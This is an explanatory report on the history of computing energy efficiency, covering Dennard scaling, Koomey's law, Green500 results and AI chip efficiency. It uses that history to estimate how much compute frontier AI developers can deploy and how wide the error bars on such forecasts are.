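# Hardware efficiency history as evidence for forecasting frontier AI compute

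## How energy efficiency sets the compute that frontier AI can use

A computer's energy efficiency is the number of operations it performs per joule of electricity. Engineers have improved it for as long as electronic computers have existed, although gains have slowed since about 2000. For most of that time, it mattered mainly to people who designed chips or paid for server rooms. It matters more widely now because the largest AI systems train in data centers that draw as much power as a city. A data center's power supply and the efficiency of its chips together limit how much computation it can do.

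Anyone who plans around AI needs to forecast how much computing capacity the leading AI developers will have in a given year, and to know how certain that forecast is. This capacity, which developers use both to train models and to run them, is called frontier compute. Only a few companies have much of it. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the inputs to AI, lists the five with the most in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The capacity these developers can use differs from what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, while Google rents out a large part of its own.

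Even the figure for present-day compute is an estimate. OpenAI, which discloses more than most companies, reported about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The top of that range is 75% above the bottom, even though the date has passed and OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. A forecast for 2030 has this uncertainty about the starting point as well as uncertainty about what changes by then.

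### Units and growth rates

The usual unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a recent frontier model takes around 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule.

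A chip's energy efficiency is easy to calculate from its specifications. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is commonly used for comparison. Its rated power, published as thermal design power (TDP), is 700 watts. TDP is the heat that the cooling system must handle, and a chip can briefly draw more power than this, but it is a fair proxy for sustained consumption under heavy load. The University of Tübingen's published specifications for its computing cluster imply that the H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing by 700 watts gives 1.4e12 FLOP per joule, which matches the value in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

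A chip's energy efficiency depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, which is indicated by names such as FP32, FP16 and FP8. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding and less energy per operation. In FP8 the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice its FP16 speed at the same rated power, so its rated efficiency doubles. Developers may not get the full doubling in practice. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), cautions that lower precision can make training less effective or leave more of the chip idle. Specification sheets also often quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. This doubles the H100's quoted speed again, but ordinary training does not get the benefit.

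Developers own or rent many kinds of chip, so analysts often express a fleet's total computing power in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak performance, and real workloads achieve only a fraction of that peak, called utilization.

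Sources quote growth sometimes as a doubling time and sometimes as a percentage a year. If a quantity doubles every T years, then

yearly growth factor = 2^(1/T)

If AI chip efficiency doubles every two years, it grows by 41% a year (2^(1/2) ≈ 1.41), while doubling every three years means growth of 26% a year. Both rates appear in published estimates. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies efficiency by about 5.7 and the slower one by 3.2. Over ten years, the factors are 32 and 10.

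### From a power connection to a training run

The link between electricity and training compute is a multiplication:

training compute = site power × share reaching the chips × FLOP per joule × utilization × seconds

Consider a site that draws 1 GW, fills its halls with H100s, and spends 100 days on one training run in FP16.

| Quantity | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1 GW | 1e9 watts |
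| Share reaching the chips | 40% | 4e8 watts |
| FLOP per joule | 1.4e12 | 5.6e20 FLOP/s at peak |
| Utilization | 40% | 2.2e20 FLOP/s achieved |
| Duration | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.9e27 FLOP in total |

The answer is about 2e27 FLOP, about four times the roughly 5e26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026. Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, already had about 1.1 GW by then, though with Amazon's chips instead of Nvidia's.

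The 40% share is one of the less certain values in the table. It is an estimate that Epoch AI published in December 2025, which starts from the power of the AI chips and multiplies it by a factor for each overhead. The factors are 1.53 for other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and internal networking, 1.14 for equipment between servers, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Their product is 2.44, so the chips receive 1/2.44 of the total power, or 41%. These factors describe peak operation and come largely from Nvidia's reference designs for its GB200 systems, which are newer than the H100.

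The chips' share of site power will differ at real sites. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts of computing equipment for each H100. With the same factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, the chip's 700 watts would be only 34% of the total. EPRI reports that xAI's data center in Memphis had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which puts the chips' share at 47%. Over these two shares, with everything else fixed, the gigawatt site would perform between 1.7e27 and 2.3e27 FLOP.

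A more avoidable error comes from the ambiguity of "site power", because companies sometimes quote the power of the whole facility and sometimes only that of the computing equipment, known as IT power. If the 1 GW in the example were IT power, the chips would receive about 57% of it and the run would reach 2.8e27 FLOP. OpenAI did not specify which it meant by 1.9 GW, but Epoch AI assigns a 90% probability to IT power in its model.

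The example assumes 40% utilization, the top of the 30–40% range that EPRI gives as typical for AI training. At 30%, the result would fall to about 1.5e27. The training duration is close to recent practice. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model for about 90.

One can apply the same multiplication to an existing model, Grok 3. xAI may have trained it for around 120 days on 100,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization comes to 4.1e26 FLOP. EPRI's white paper gives roughly 4e26. This agreement is limited confirmation, because outside estimates of training compute usually come from this kind of calculation. EPRI is also not fully independent of Epoch AI, which prepared the white paper's graphs and supplied much of its data. Much of the public evidence on these quantities traces back to Epoch AI.

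A developer's total compute is also much larger than one training run. Ostrovsky reports that the final run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of three developers, including OpenAI, with experiments and unreleased models taking much of the rest. Serving users requires additional compute. The first three terms of the identity still give the peak FLOP/s of the whole fleet, but the developer divides the fleet's time among these uses.

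The share of power reaching the chips and the utilization cannot exceed 100%, and practical limits leave little room for either to grow. Training duration is also limited, since EPRI cites an estimate that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later, with better hardware and algorithms, and finished at the same time. Any expansion of compute over many years therefore depends on increases in site power and FLOP per joule.

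EPRI's illustrative figures divide the growth in frontier training compute, about fourfold a year, among longer training runs, more efficient chips and more power. If training runs lengthen by 26% a year and chips become 40% more efficient, power has to grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. On a logarithmic scale, where yearly factors add instead of multiplying, efficiency supplies roughly a quarter of the growth in compute and power nearly three fifths. Efficiency has contributed less than power, but it adds no demand on the grid and matters more if power becomes hard to get.

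### Power, money and chip supply

Whether electricity becomes hard to get is a separate question from how fast chips improve. A shortage of electricity, money, or chip manufacturing capacity can stop a developer from adding compute. Whichever limit the developer reaches first is the binding constraint, and it determines how much a gain in efficiency helps.

Suppose a developer that has been installing H100s switches to GB200 systems, which use chips from Nvidia's next generation. According to figures in Epoch AI's documentation, each new chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents and needs 2,090 watts of IT power, against 1,453 for an H100. If chip supply is the constraint, the developer gets the same number of chips and adds 2.53 times as much capacity as it would with H100s. If power is the constraint, it can run fewer of the new chips and adds only 1.76 times as much, which equals the gain in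 operations per joule. Under a power limit, an error in an efficiency forecast therefore causes the same percentage error in the compute forecast.

If money is the constraint, the compute a developer can use depends mainly on price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Energy efficiency has only a small effect, through the electricity bill. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of 1 GW of capacity at up to $50 billion. Running 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the range of average US prices since 2000 that Ostrovsky shows, this costs $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. A chip that halved this bill would not let the developer buy many more chips.

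Energy efficiency and price-performance tend to improve together because both benefit from better chip designs and smaller transistors, but they improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in price-performance at about 30% a year, against the 40% for the energy efficiency of leading chips. If a forecast uses one rate where the other applies, its error will grow over time.

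Observers disagree about which constraint currently limits AI compute. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists tighter supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with delays to grid connections. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, and demand for them exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An article in The Information introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI computing treats capital as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on Anthropic's buildout. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it, even though Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the program. But Anthropic is only one company, it is growing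 very fast, and Google and Broadcom back much of the debt, so its experience may not generalize to smaller firms.

Ostrovsky expects the power supply to keep up, reasoning that an operator willing to pay for the chips will usually pay for the electricity too. This is plausible over several years. Over shorter periods, a site's grid connection and generators fix how much power it has, so how much more it can compute depends on the efficiency of the next chips. It therefore seems safest to assume that the binding constraint can change from year to year and from company to company.

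### Roadmaps and timeline models

People have been forecasting chip efficiency since long before the AI boom, and many of their forecasts are in semiconductor industry roadmaps. These shared documents set out the transistor sizes, speeds and power levels that chipmakers and their suppliers expect or need to reach each year, often for about fifteen years ahead. The best-known series is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) has succeeded.

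A compute-based timeline model forecasts when AI capabilities will arrive by estimating when developers will have enough compute to produce them. Most such models use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Hardware forecasts are therefore direct inputs to these models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, measures capacity in H100-equivalents.

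Judging the hardware part of such a model starts with why efficiency growth slowed after 2000, because the causes help show whether it could slow again. The growth rate needs careful measurement, since it depends on which chips, precision and years one includes. Past roadmaps and targets show how far well-informed people missed, and the size of their misses is the best available guide to how wide a new forecast's error bars should be. One can then use those error bars when converting efficiency into compute, and calculate how many years a plausible mistake would add to or take off a timeline.

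## Why efficiency gains slowed when Dennard scaling ended

Until the early 2000s, chipmakers could lower a transistor's voltage as they made it smaller, and the lower voltage accounted for most of the energy saved. Voltage then almost stopped falling, so although transistors kept shrinking, each reduction in size saved much less energy than it would have under Dennard scaling.

### The 1974 scaling rules

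A transistor is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel in the silicon beneath it. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. The transistor turns on when the gate voltage reaches a level called the threshold voltage. The supply voltage, which powers the circuit, is higher than the threshold voltage.

If engineers shorten only the channel, the transistor starts to turn on at too low a voltage. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) avoided this by dividing the voltages and all the dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor. They also increased the concentration of impurities that gives the silicon its electrical properties by that factor. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same throughout the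 transistor, so a smaller transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the larger one.

The other quantities follow from these changes. Capacitance, the charge a component stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by a factor of k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. Voltage and current both fall by k, so the transistor's resistance stays the same, and it charges the smaller capacitance in 1/k of the time. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k².

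| Quantity | Multiply by | With k = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.50 |
| Area per circuit | 1/k² | 0.50 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the result that engineers now call Dennard scaling. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many circuits, each running 1.41 times as fast, without producing more heat. The IBM team tested the rules with k = 5, building transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometers (nm) thick. The measured currents of the two sizes matched closely once the team rescaled the axes by five.

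Dennard scaling is different from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Dennard scaling made Moore's law possible, since a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. This holds if all the transistors run at full speed. But transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, and designers had to find other ways to limit the heat.

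The standard equation for the power that a circuit uses in switching is:

switching power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Activity is the share of clock cycles in which the circuit switches, and frequency is the number of clock cycles per second. Without these two terms, the equation gives the energy per switch, which is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under Dennard's rules, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of k, so energy per switch falls by a factor of k³. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts k at about 1.4 for a typical chip manufacturing generation.

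### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor still lets a little current through when its gate voltage is below the threshold voltage. This leakage current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops further. An "off" transistor has a gate voltage of zero, so lowering the threshold increases its leakage exponentially. Temperature largely determines how fast the leakage rises, and making the transistor smaller does not slow it.

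Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, estimate that lowering the threshold voltage by about 100 millivolts (mV) increases leakage tenfold at high operating temperature. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005) calculated that a simple circuit from the 90 nm generation, with a 1-volt supply, works best with a threshold of 182 mV, and reported that power use is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. By these figures, another full step of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold by 53 mV and multiply the leakage current by about 3.4. Allowing for the lower supply voltage and the halving of switching power, leakage would rise from 30% of switching power to roughly 145%. The chip would use more total power than if its designers had left the voltage unchanged.

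Designers could instead keep the threshold voltage fixed and lower only the supply voltage. This saves energy but slows the transistor, because its speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. As the supply approaches the threshold, more speed is lost for each unit of energy saved. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that circuits running below the threshold use about half the energy per operation of an efficient low-voltage design, but are 100 to 1,000 times slower.

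The insulator reached a limit at about the same time. Dennard's rules require it to get thinner in each generation, but by 2006 it was so thin that electrons tunneled through it, adding a second kind of leakage.

The supply voltage had never followed the 1974 rules exactly. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s to keep new chips compatible with existing systems. It then fell roughly in proportion to transistor size until the 130 nm generation, which reached the market in 2001. In high-performance processors, the decline slowed one generation earlier. By the 90 nm generation, in 2004, supply voltages were 1 to 1.2 volts and leakage was a significant part of total power.

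### One generation with and without voltage scaling

To see how much the stalled voltage matters, suppose a new generation arrives every two years with k = 1.41. This is close to the historical pace. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* finds that dimensions shrank to about 0.735 of their previous size every two years from 1995 to 2015, or k = 1.36.

If voltage scales fully, energy per switch falls by a factor of 1.41³, or 2.8. If voltage is fixed, only the lower capacitance reduces energy, by a factor of 1.41. Dennard and his coauthors found in 2006 that voltage had fallen over many generations with the square root of transistor length, more slowly than the original rules required. At that rate, voltage squared falls by a factor of 1.41 and energy per switch by a factor of 2.

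| | Voltage scales fully | Voltage follows the square root of length | Voltage is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in energy per switch, per generation | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Doubling time of efficiency | 1.33 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Growth per year | 68% | 41% | 19% |
| Gain over ten years | 181 times | 32 times | 5.7 times |

In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger put the measured doubling time at about 1.6 years before 2000 and 2.6 years afterward. The calculation therefore gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size. It is an especially poor guide to the earlier period, because the 1.6-year average goes back to the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s.

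The calculation omits leakage, which makes the true savings smaller. It assumes that wires shrink along with the transistors and work just as well, although narrow wires have higher resistance and need extra circuits to boost the signal. It also assumes that an operation always takes the same number of switches, so it excludes improvements in chip design. This last omission probably explains most of the gap after 2000. Efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years grows about 14 times in a decade, against 5.7 times in the fixed-voltage case, so other improvements must have contributed a factor of at least 2.5.

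### Flat clock speeds, more cores and dark silicon

If voltage stays fixed and designers still raise the frequency by a factor of k each generation, each circuit uses as much power as before. Twice as many circuits fit in the same area, so power per unit area doubles every generation.

Processors had little room for this because their designers had already used most of the available cooling. Before the slowdown, designers had divided the work into shorter steps to raise clock frequencies about twofold per generation, well above the 1.41-fold increase that Dennard's rules provide. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose 30-fold while voltage was mostly either constant or falling on schedule. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip, and processors had reached it by the early 2000s.

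Clock speeds then leveled off at a few gigahertz, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (Suarez, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to around 2004. A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, so two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed while using less power, if the program can divide its work between them.

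Even with multiple cores, the number of transistors was growing faster than the energy per switch was falling. The result was dark silicon, the fraction of a chip that has to stay off at all times because there is not enough power to run it. Computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh described this problem in a MIRI interview, *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, estimated how large this fraction would become. They combined three models:

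- A transistor model projected area, speed and power from the 45 nm generation to 8 nm, using either the ITRS roadmap or a more cautious set of projections.
- A core model described the best combinations of performance, power and area that real cores had achieved, based mainly on about 20 Intel and AMD processors.
- A chip model calculated how fast many such cores would run 12 parallel programs from a standard benchmark suite.

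They then searched for the fastest possible chip in each generation, limiting the cores to 125 watts and 111 square millimeters, the values for an existing four-core processor.

Under the roadmap's projections, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Average performance would rise 7.9 times by 2024, far short of the 32 times that doubling in each of five generations would give. Under the cautious projections, it would rise only 3.7 times. Work that had to be done in sequence also limited performance, and eight of the 12 programs sped up by no more than 10 times for this reason, even with practically unlimited power.

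A 7.9-fold gain by 2024 is about 16% a year. Since the power budget was fixed, this was also roughly a forecast of energy efficiency for general-purpose chips. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown much faster, at about 40% a year. The study may still have been right about the programs it modeled. AI consists largely of multiplications that can run in parallel, which makes it more like the graphics program that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried as an exception. For that program, the best chip at 8 nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. Their model also left out specialized circuits, which have since become central to AI chips. And manufacturers did not keep power fixed. The H100 is rated at 700 watts.

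Dark silicon was a projection that assumed certain constraints, and designers had other options. In *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued that cores did not have to go dark. Horowitz and colleagues had already pointed out that a manufacturer could make the chip smaller or fill it with specialized units that are rarely all active at once.

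### What has kept efficiency rising

The gains since voltage stalled have come from several sources, and they differ in how often designers can use them again.

| Source | How it saves energy | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower capacitance | Smaller transistors and shorter wires hold less charge | Yes, for as long as both keep shrinking |
| New transistor materials and shapes | Better control of the channel reduces leakage and permits a slightly lower voltage | Occasionally, with one step per redesign |
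| Specialized circuits | One instruction starts many multiplications, so less energy goes to control | Mostly once for each type of workload |
| Lower precision | Multipliers are smaller and there is less data to move | Only until the numbers become too coarse |
| Sparsity | The chip skips multiplications by zero | Once for a given pattern of zeros |
| Packaging | Data travels a shorter distance between chips and memory | Several times, but it saves only on moving data |

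Lower capacitance is the steadiest of these. Horowitz and colleagues expected it to cut energy per circuit by a factor of 1.4 per generation, the fixed-voltage case above. But its effect may be weakening. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) describes each new manufacturing generation as bringing smaller gains than the last.

The transistor redesigns dealt mainly with leakage. In 2007, Intel introduced chips with a new insulating material that could be thicker with the same electrical effect, which reduced tunneling. Manufacturers later replaced flat transistors with ones whose channel stands up as a fin, so that the gate surrounds it on three sides. This gives the gate better control over the channel, which brings leakage closer to the minimum that temperature allows, but not below it.

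Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were already more specialized than ordinary processors. Suarez and colleagues attribute GPUs' lower energy per operation to slower clocks and note that GPUs omit much of the machinery that ordinary processors use to finish each task quickly. Nvidia then added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 32-bit speed of ordinary GPU cores had leveled off relative to memory bandwidth before Tensor Cores raised it again.

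According to Horowitz and colleagues, sending data off a chip takes about ten times as much energy as sending it over an on-chip link. Designers can save part of that extra energy by putting two components in one package.

Nvidia's slide deck *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the speed of a single chip at running AI models rose 1,000-fold in ten years. It attributes a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. A later version, on the website of the National Academies, extends the comparison to the B200 chip and reports a 5,000-fold gain in speed and a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency over 12 years. It attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, about 3 to manufacturing, and 2 each to sparsity and a larger chip area.

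A 1,250-fold efficiency gain in 12 years is a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than under ideal Dennard scaling. But most of this gain cannot be repeated. The slides start with 32-bit numbers and end with 4-bit ones, which is three halvings, and only two more would leave a single bit. Dividing out number formats and sparsity leaves a gain of about 20-fold, or a doubling every 2.8 years, close to the rate Koomey and Naffziger measured for computers in general after 2000. The 20-fold figure is rough because it assumes that each factor improved efficiency as much as it improved speed. Complex instructions may account for most of this remaining gain.

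These are a manufacturer's peak performance figures, and they include gains from sparsity that ordinary training does not get. Even so, they suggest that a forecaster who extends the recent trend is assuming designers will keep finding one-time gains about as large as the old ones. They may well do so, but shrinking transistors no longer provides gains of that size automatically, as it did under Dennard scaling.

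### What engineers knew in advance

Dennard and colleagues identified the main obstacle in the same 1974 paper that set out the rules. They wrote that the transistor's behavior below threshold "does not scale as desired", and showed that it would scale only if the operating temperature were lowered by the same factor k, which would upset the other rules. They considered this mainly a problem for memory chips, which need very low leakage to hold their data.

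They also warned that when a wire shrinks by a factor of k in every dimension, its resistance rises by k. So does the current through each unit of its cross-section, which can wear the wire out. Signals take as long as before to travel along it, even though the transistors at each end are faster. They described these problems as minor for the chips of the time but significant at widths of around a micrometer, which commercial chips reached in the 1980s.

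By the 1990s, engineers also had a fairly clear idea of the timing. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the engineering literature, describes a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi discussed the threshold voltage's failure to scale. They concluded that neither this nor tunneling through the insulator would cause much trouble before 2004, which turned out to be about right. According to the review, engineers foresaw the problems long before they became critical but were much less sure how to solve them. For example, work on the new insulating material began in the mid-1990s and took more than a decade of trial and error.

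Estimates of how much the solutions would help were less reliable. In 2006, Dennard and his coauthors calculated that two further generations could cut energy per operation about sevenfold with no loss of speed, if manufacturers lowered the voltage and solved the problem of variation between transistors. They presented this as a potential gain, not a forecast. Two generations usually take four years, and at the measured doubling time of 2.6 years, efficiency would have risen only about threefold in that time.

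Horowitz and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2005, writing that many of the "magic bullets" for saving energy had already been used. But they expected specialized hardware and parallelism to help, and in 2011 the National Research Council also considered application-specific circuits promising. Both described the approach that AI chips later took, several years before Nvidia built its first Tensor Core.

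## Choosing a measure of efficiency and reading its record

Published estimates of how fast energy efficiency has improved since 2000 range from about 26% to 55% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies efficiency by 10 and the higher one by 82. Most of the gap exists because researchers measured different kinds of efficiency, so a forecaster has to decide which kind matters before picking a rate.

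### Four choices

A computer's efficiency at full speed can differ greatly from its efficiency over a normal year. Most laptops are idle nearly all the time, so their electricity use depends mainly on their idle power draw. Data centers run AI chips almost nonstop, as Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) notes, so peak efficiency is the better guide to frontier compute.

One can measure the efficiency of a chip alone or of the whole system that contains it. The H100 performs up to 67 trillion FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic at a rated power of 700 watts, or about 96 GFLOPS per watt (one GFLOPS per watt is a billion FLOP per joule). Otus, a German supercomputer that uses H100s, reached 68 GFLOPS per watt in a measured test, or 71% of the chip's rated efficiency, according to TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's fastest supercomputers. The system's efficiency is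 lower because its other components also use power and its chips do not run at peak speed throughout the test. A gap like this affects the growth rate of efficiency only if it widens or narrows over time.

The choice between tracking the best chips and average ones also matters. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that speed per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew by about 60% a year, against 38% for AI chips in general at 16 bits. They attribute the difference to the largest systems using the best chips available. Frontier developers also buy leading chips, so leading chips are the right ones to track for new purchases. Their existing fleets are less efficient. If efficiency grows 30% a year, a fleet whose chips are two years old on average is about 60% as efficient as a new one.

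The last choice, whether to hold precision fixed, makes the most difference for AI chips. The two most recent Nvidia designs in the data behind *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, are the B200 of 2024 and the B300 of 2025. They have the same 16-bit speed, but the B300 has a higher rated power, so it performs about 9% fewer 16-bit operations per joule. In 4-bit arithmetic, it performs about 40% more operations per joule, in line with the usual yearly improvement.

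### Koomey's law and its revision

The longest record covers general-purpose computers. In 2011, Jonathan Koomey and three coauthors published estimates of how many computations per kilowatt-hour machines built from 1946 to 2009 could perform at full speed. They fitted a single exponential trend, now known as Koomey's law, with a doubling time of 1.57 years, often rounded to 1.6 years or 18 months. Because the record counts general-purpose computations rather than FLOP, one can compare its growth rate with that of AI chips, but not its level.

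Koomey later explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the 2011 paper had not looked closely at the years after 2000. When he returned to the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. Newer data from the chipmaker AMD, covering 2008 to 2016, fell almost exactly on this slower trend.

One fitted line can hide such a large change. If efficiency doubled every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.6 years from 2000 to 2009, then by 2009 it would have been less than a quarter of what the earlier trend implied. But it would also have grown by about 11 orders of magnitude since 1946, so on a logarithmic chart the shortfall would take up only about 6% of the height and could easily be mistaken for ordinary scatter between machines. A line fitted to data spread evenly over the 63 years would give a doubling time of 1.63 years,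 compared with 1.60 before 2000.

The slowdown began around 2000, but Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, reported it only in 2015, in IEEE Spectrum, according to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*. Some researchers still use the original rate for comparison. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) compares supercomputers with a version of Koomey's law in which efficiency doubles every 18 months.

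Rounding adds a smaller error. In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger illustrate the slowdown with rounded doubling times of 1.5 and 2.5 years, which give gains of 100-fold and 16-fold per decade. Their measured values of 1.6 and 2.6 years give 76-fold and 14-fold.

A long record that fits a straight line well is weak evidence that the latest rate is unchanged, especially when the earlier growth was enormous. A forecaster can check for a recent change by fitting the most recent decade separately, although that estimate will be noisier because a decade contains only a few generations of chips.

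### Why typical use improved faster

Koomey and Naffziger argued that for most computers the slowdown at full speed mattered less than it seemed. A typical computer runs at its peak for only 1–2% of the time, by their estimate, which uses a battery-life test as a stand-in for real use. They therefore distinguished two measures:

peak efficiency = computations per hour at full speed / kilowatt-hours per hour at full speed

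typical-use efficiency = computations per year / kilowatt-hours per year

Suppose a laptop runs at full speed 1% of the time, drawing 20 watts, and idles at 2 watts the rest of the time. Its average power is 2.18 watts. Halving the idle power lowers the average to 1.19 watts and raises typical-use efficiency by 83%, even though the processor is no more efficient at full speed.

No agreed record exists of how many computations people's computers perform in a year. Koomey and Naffziger instead measured the efficiency of AMD's notebook computers by dividing an index of maximum speed by an index of average power. This assumes that the share of a machine's capacity people use stays constant as machines get faster. By this measure, efficiency doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, nearly the old pace.

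The difference between the two measures is clearest for servers, because a standard benchmark gives both for the same machines. From 2009 to 2016, servers' peak efficiency doubled every 2.9 years, while their typical-use efficiency, calculated from peak speed and the power drawn at 10% load, doubled every 1.7 years.

Koomey and Naffziger pointed out that the faster rate could not last. In the laptop example, eliminating all idle power would leave an average of 0.2 watts, all from running at full speed. After that, typical-use efficiency could improve only as fast as peak efficiency. Large data center operators such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already close to that point. They kept their servers much busier than ordinary companies did, and their efficiency was improving at about the same rate as peak efficiency. For the same reason, the 1.7-year doubling is a poor basis for forecasting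 AI compute.

### The most efficient supercomputers

The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by the speed they achieve per watt on the Linpack benchmark, which solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The results reflect complete machines doing real calculations, unlike a chip's specifications.

Benhari and colleagues report that the best result rose from 4.5 GFLOPS per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, about a 14.5-fold gain in ten years. That is 31% a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. This rate matches the one Koomey found for general-purpose computers after 2000. Some of the gain came from systems with GPUs replacing those with only ordinary processors at the top of the list.

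Progress on the list then almost stopped. JEDI, a German system, led in November 2024 with 72.7 GFLOPS per watt, according to TOP500 (2024). KAIROS, in Toulouse, led in June 2026 with 73.28. The best result rose by only 12% from 2023 to June 2026, whereas growth of 31% a year would have more than doubled it.

One reason is that the list contains few new chips. The ten most efficient systems in June 2026 all used H100s, Nvidia's closely related GH200, or AMD's MI300A. The H100 design dates from 2022. In November 2026, only 27 of the 500 systems on the main TOP500 list were new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this to AI data centers absorbing the new hardware.

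The benchmark's 64-bit precision is another reason, because AI work does not need 64-bit arithmetic and Nvidia has been replacing 64-bit circuits on its chips with other circuits. MIT FutureTech found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100. By 2025, AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at this precision. A supercomputer built from Nvidia's newest chips could therefore score worse on the Green500 while doing far more AI work per joule.

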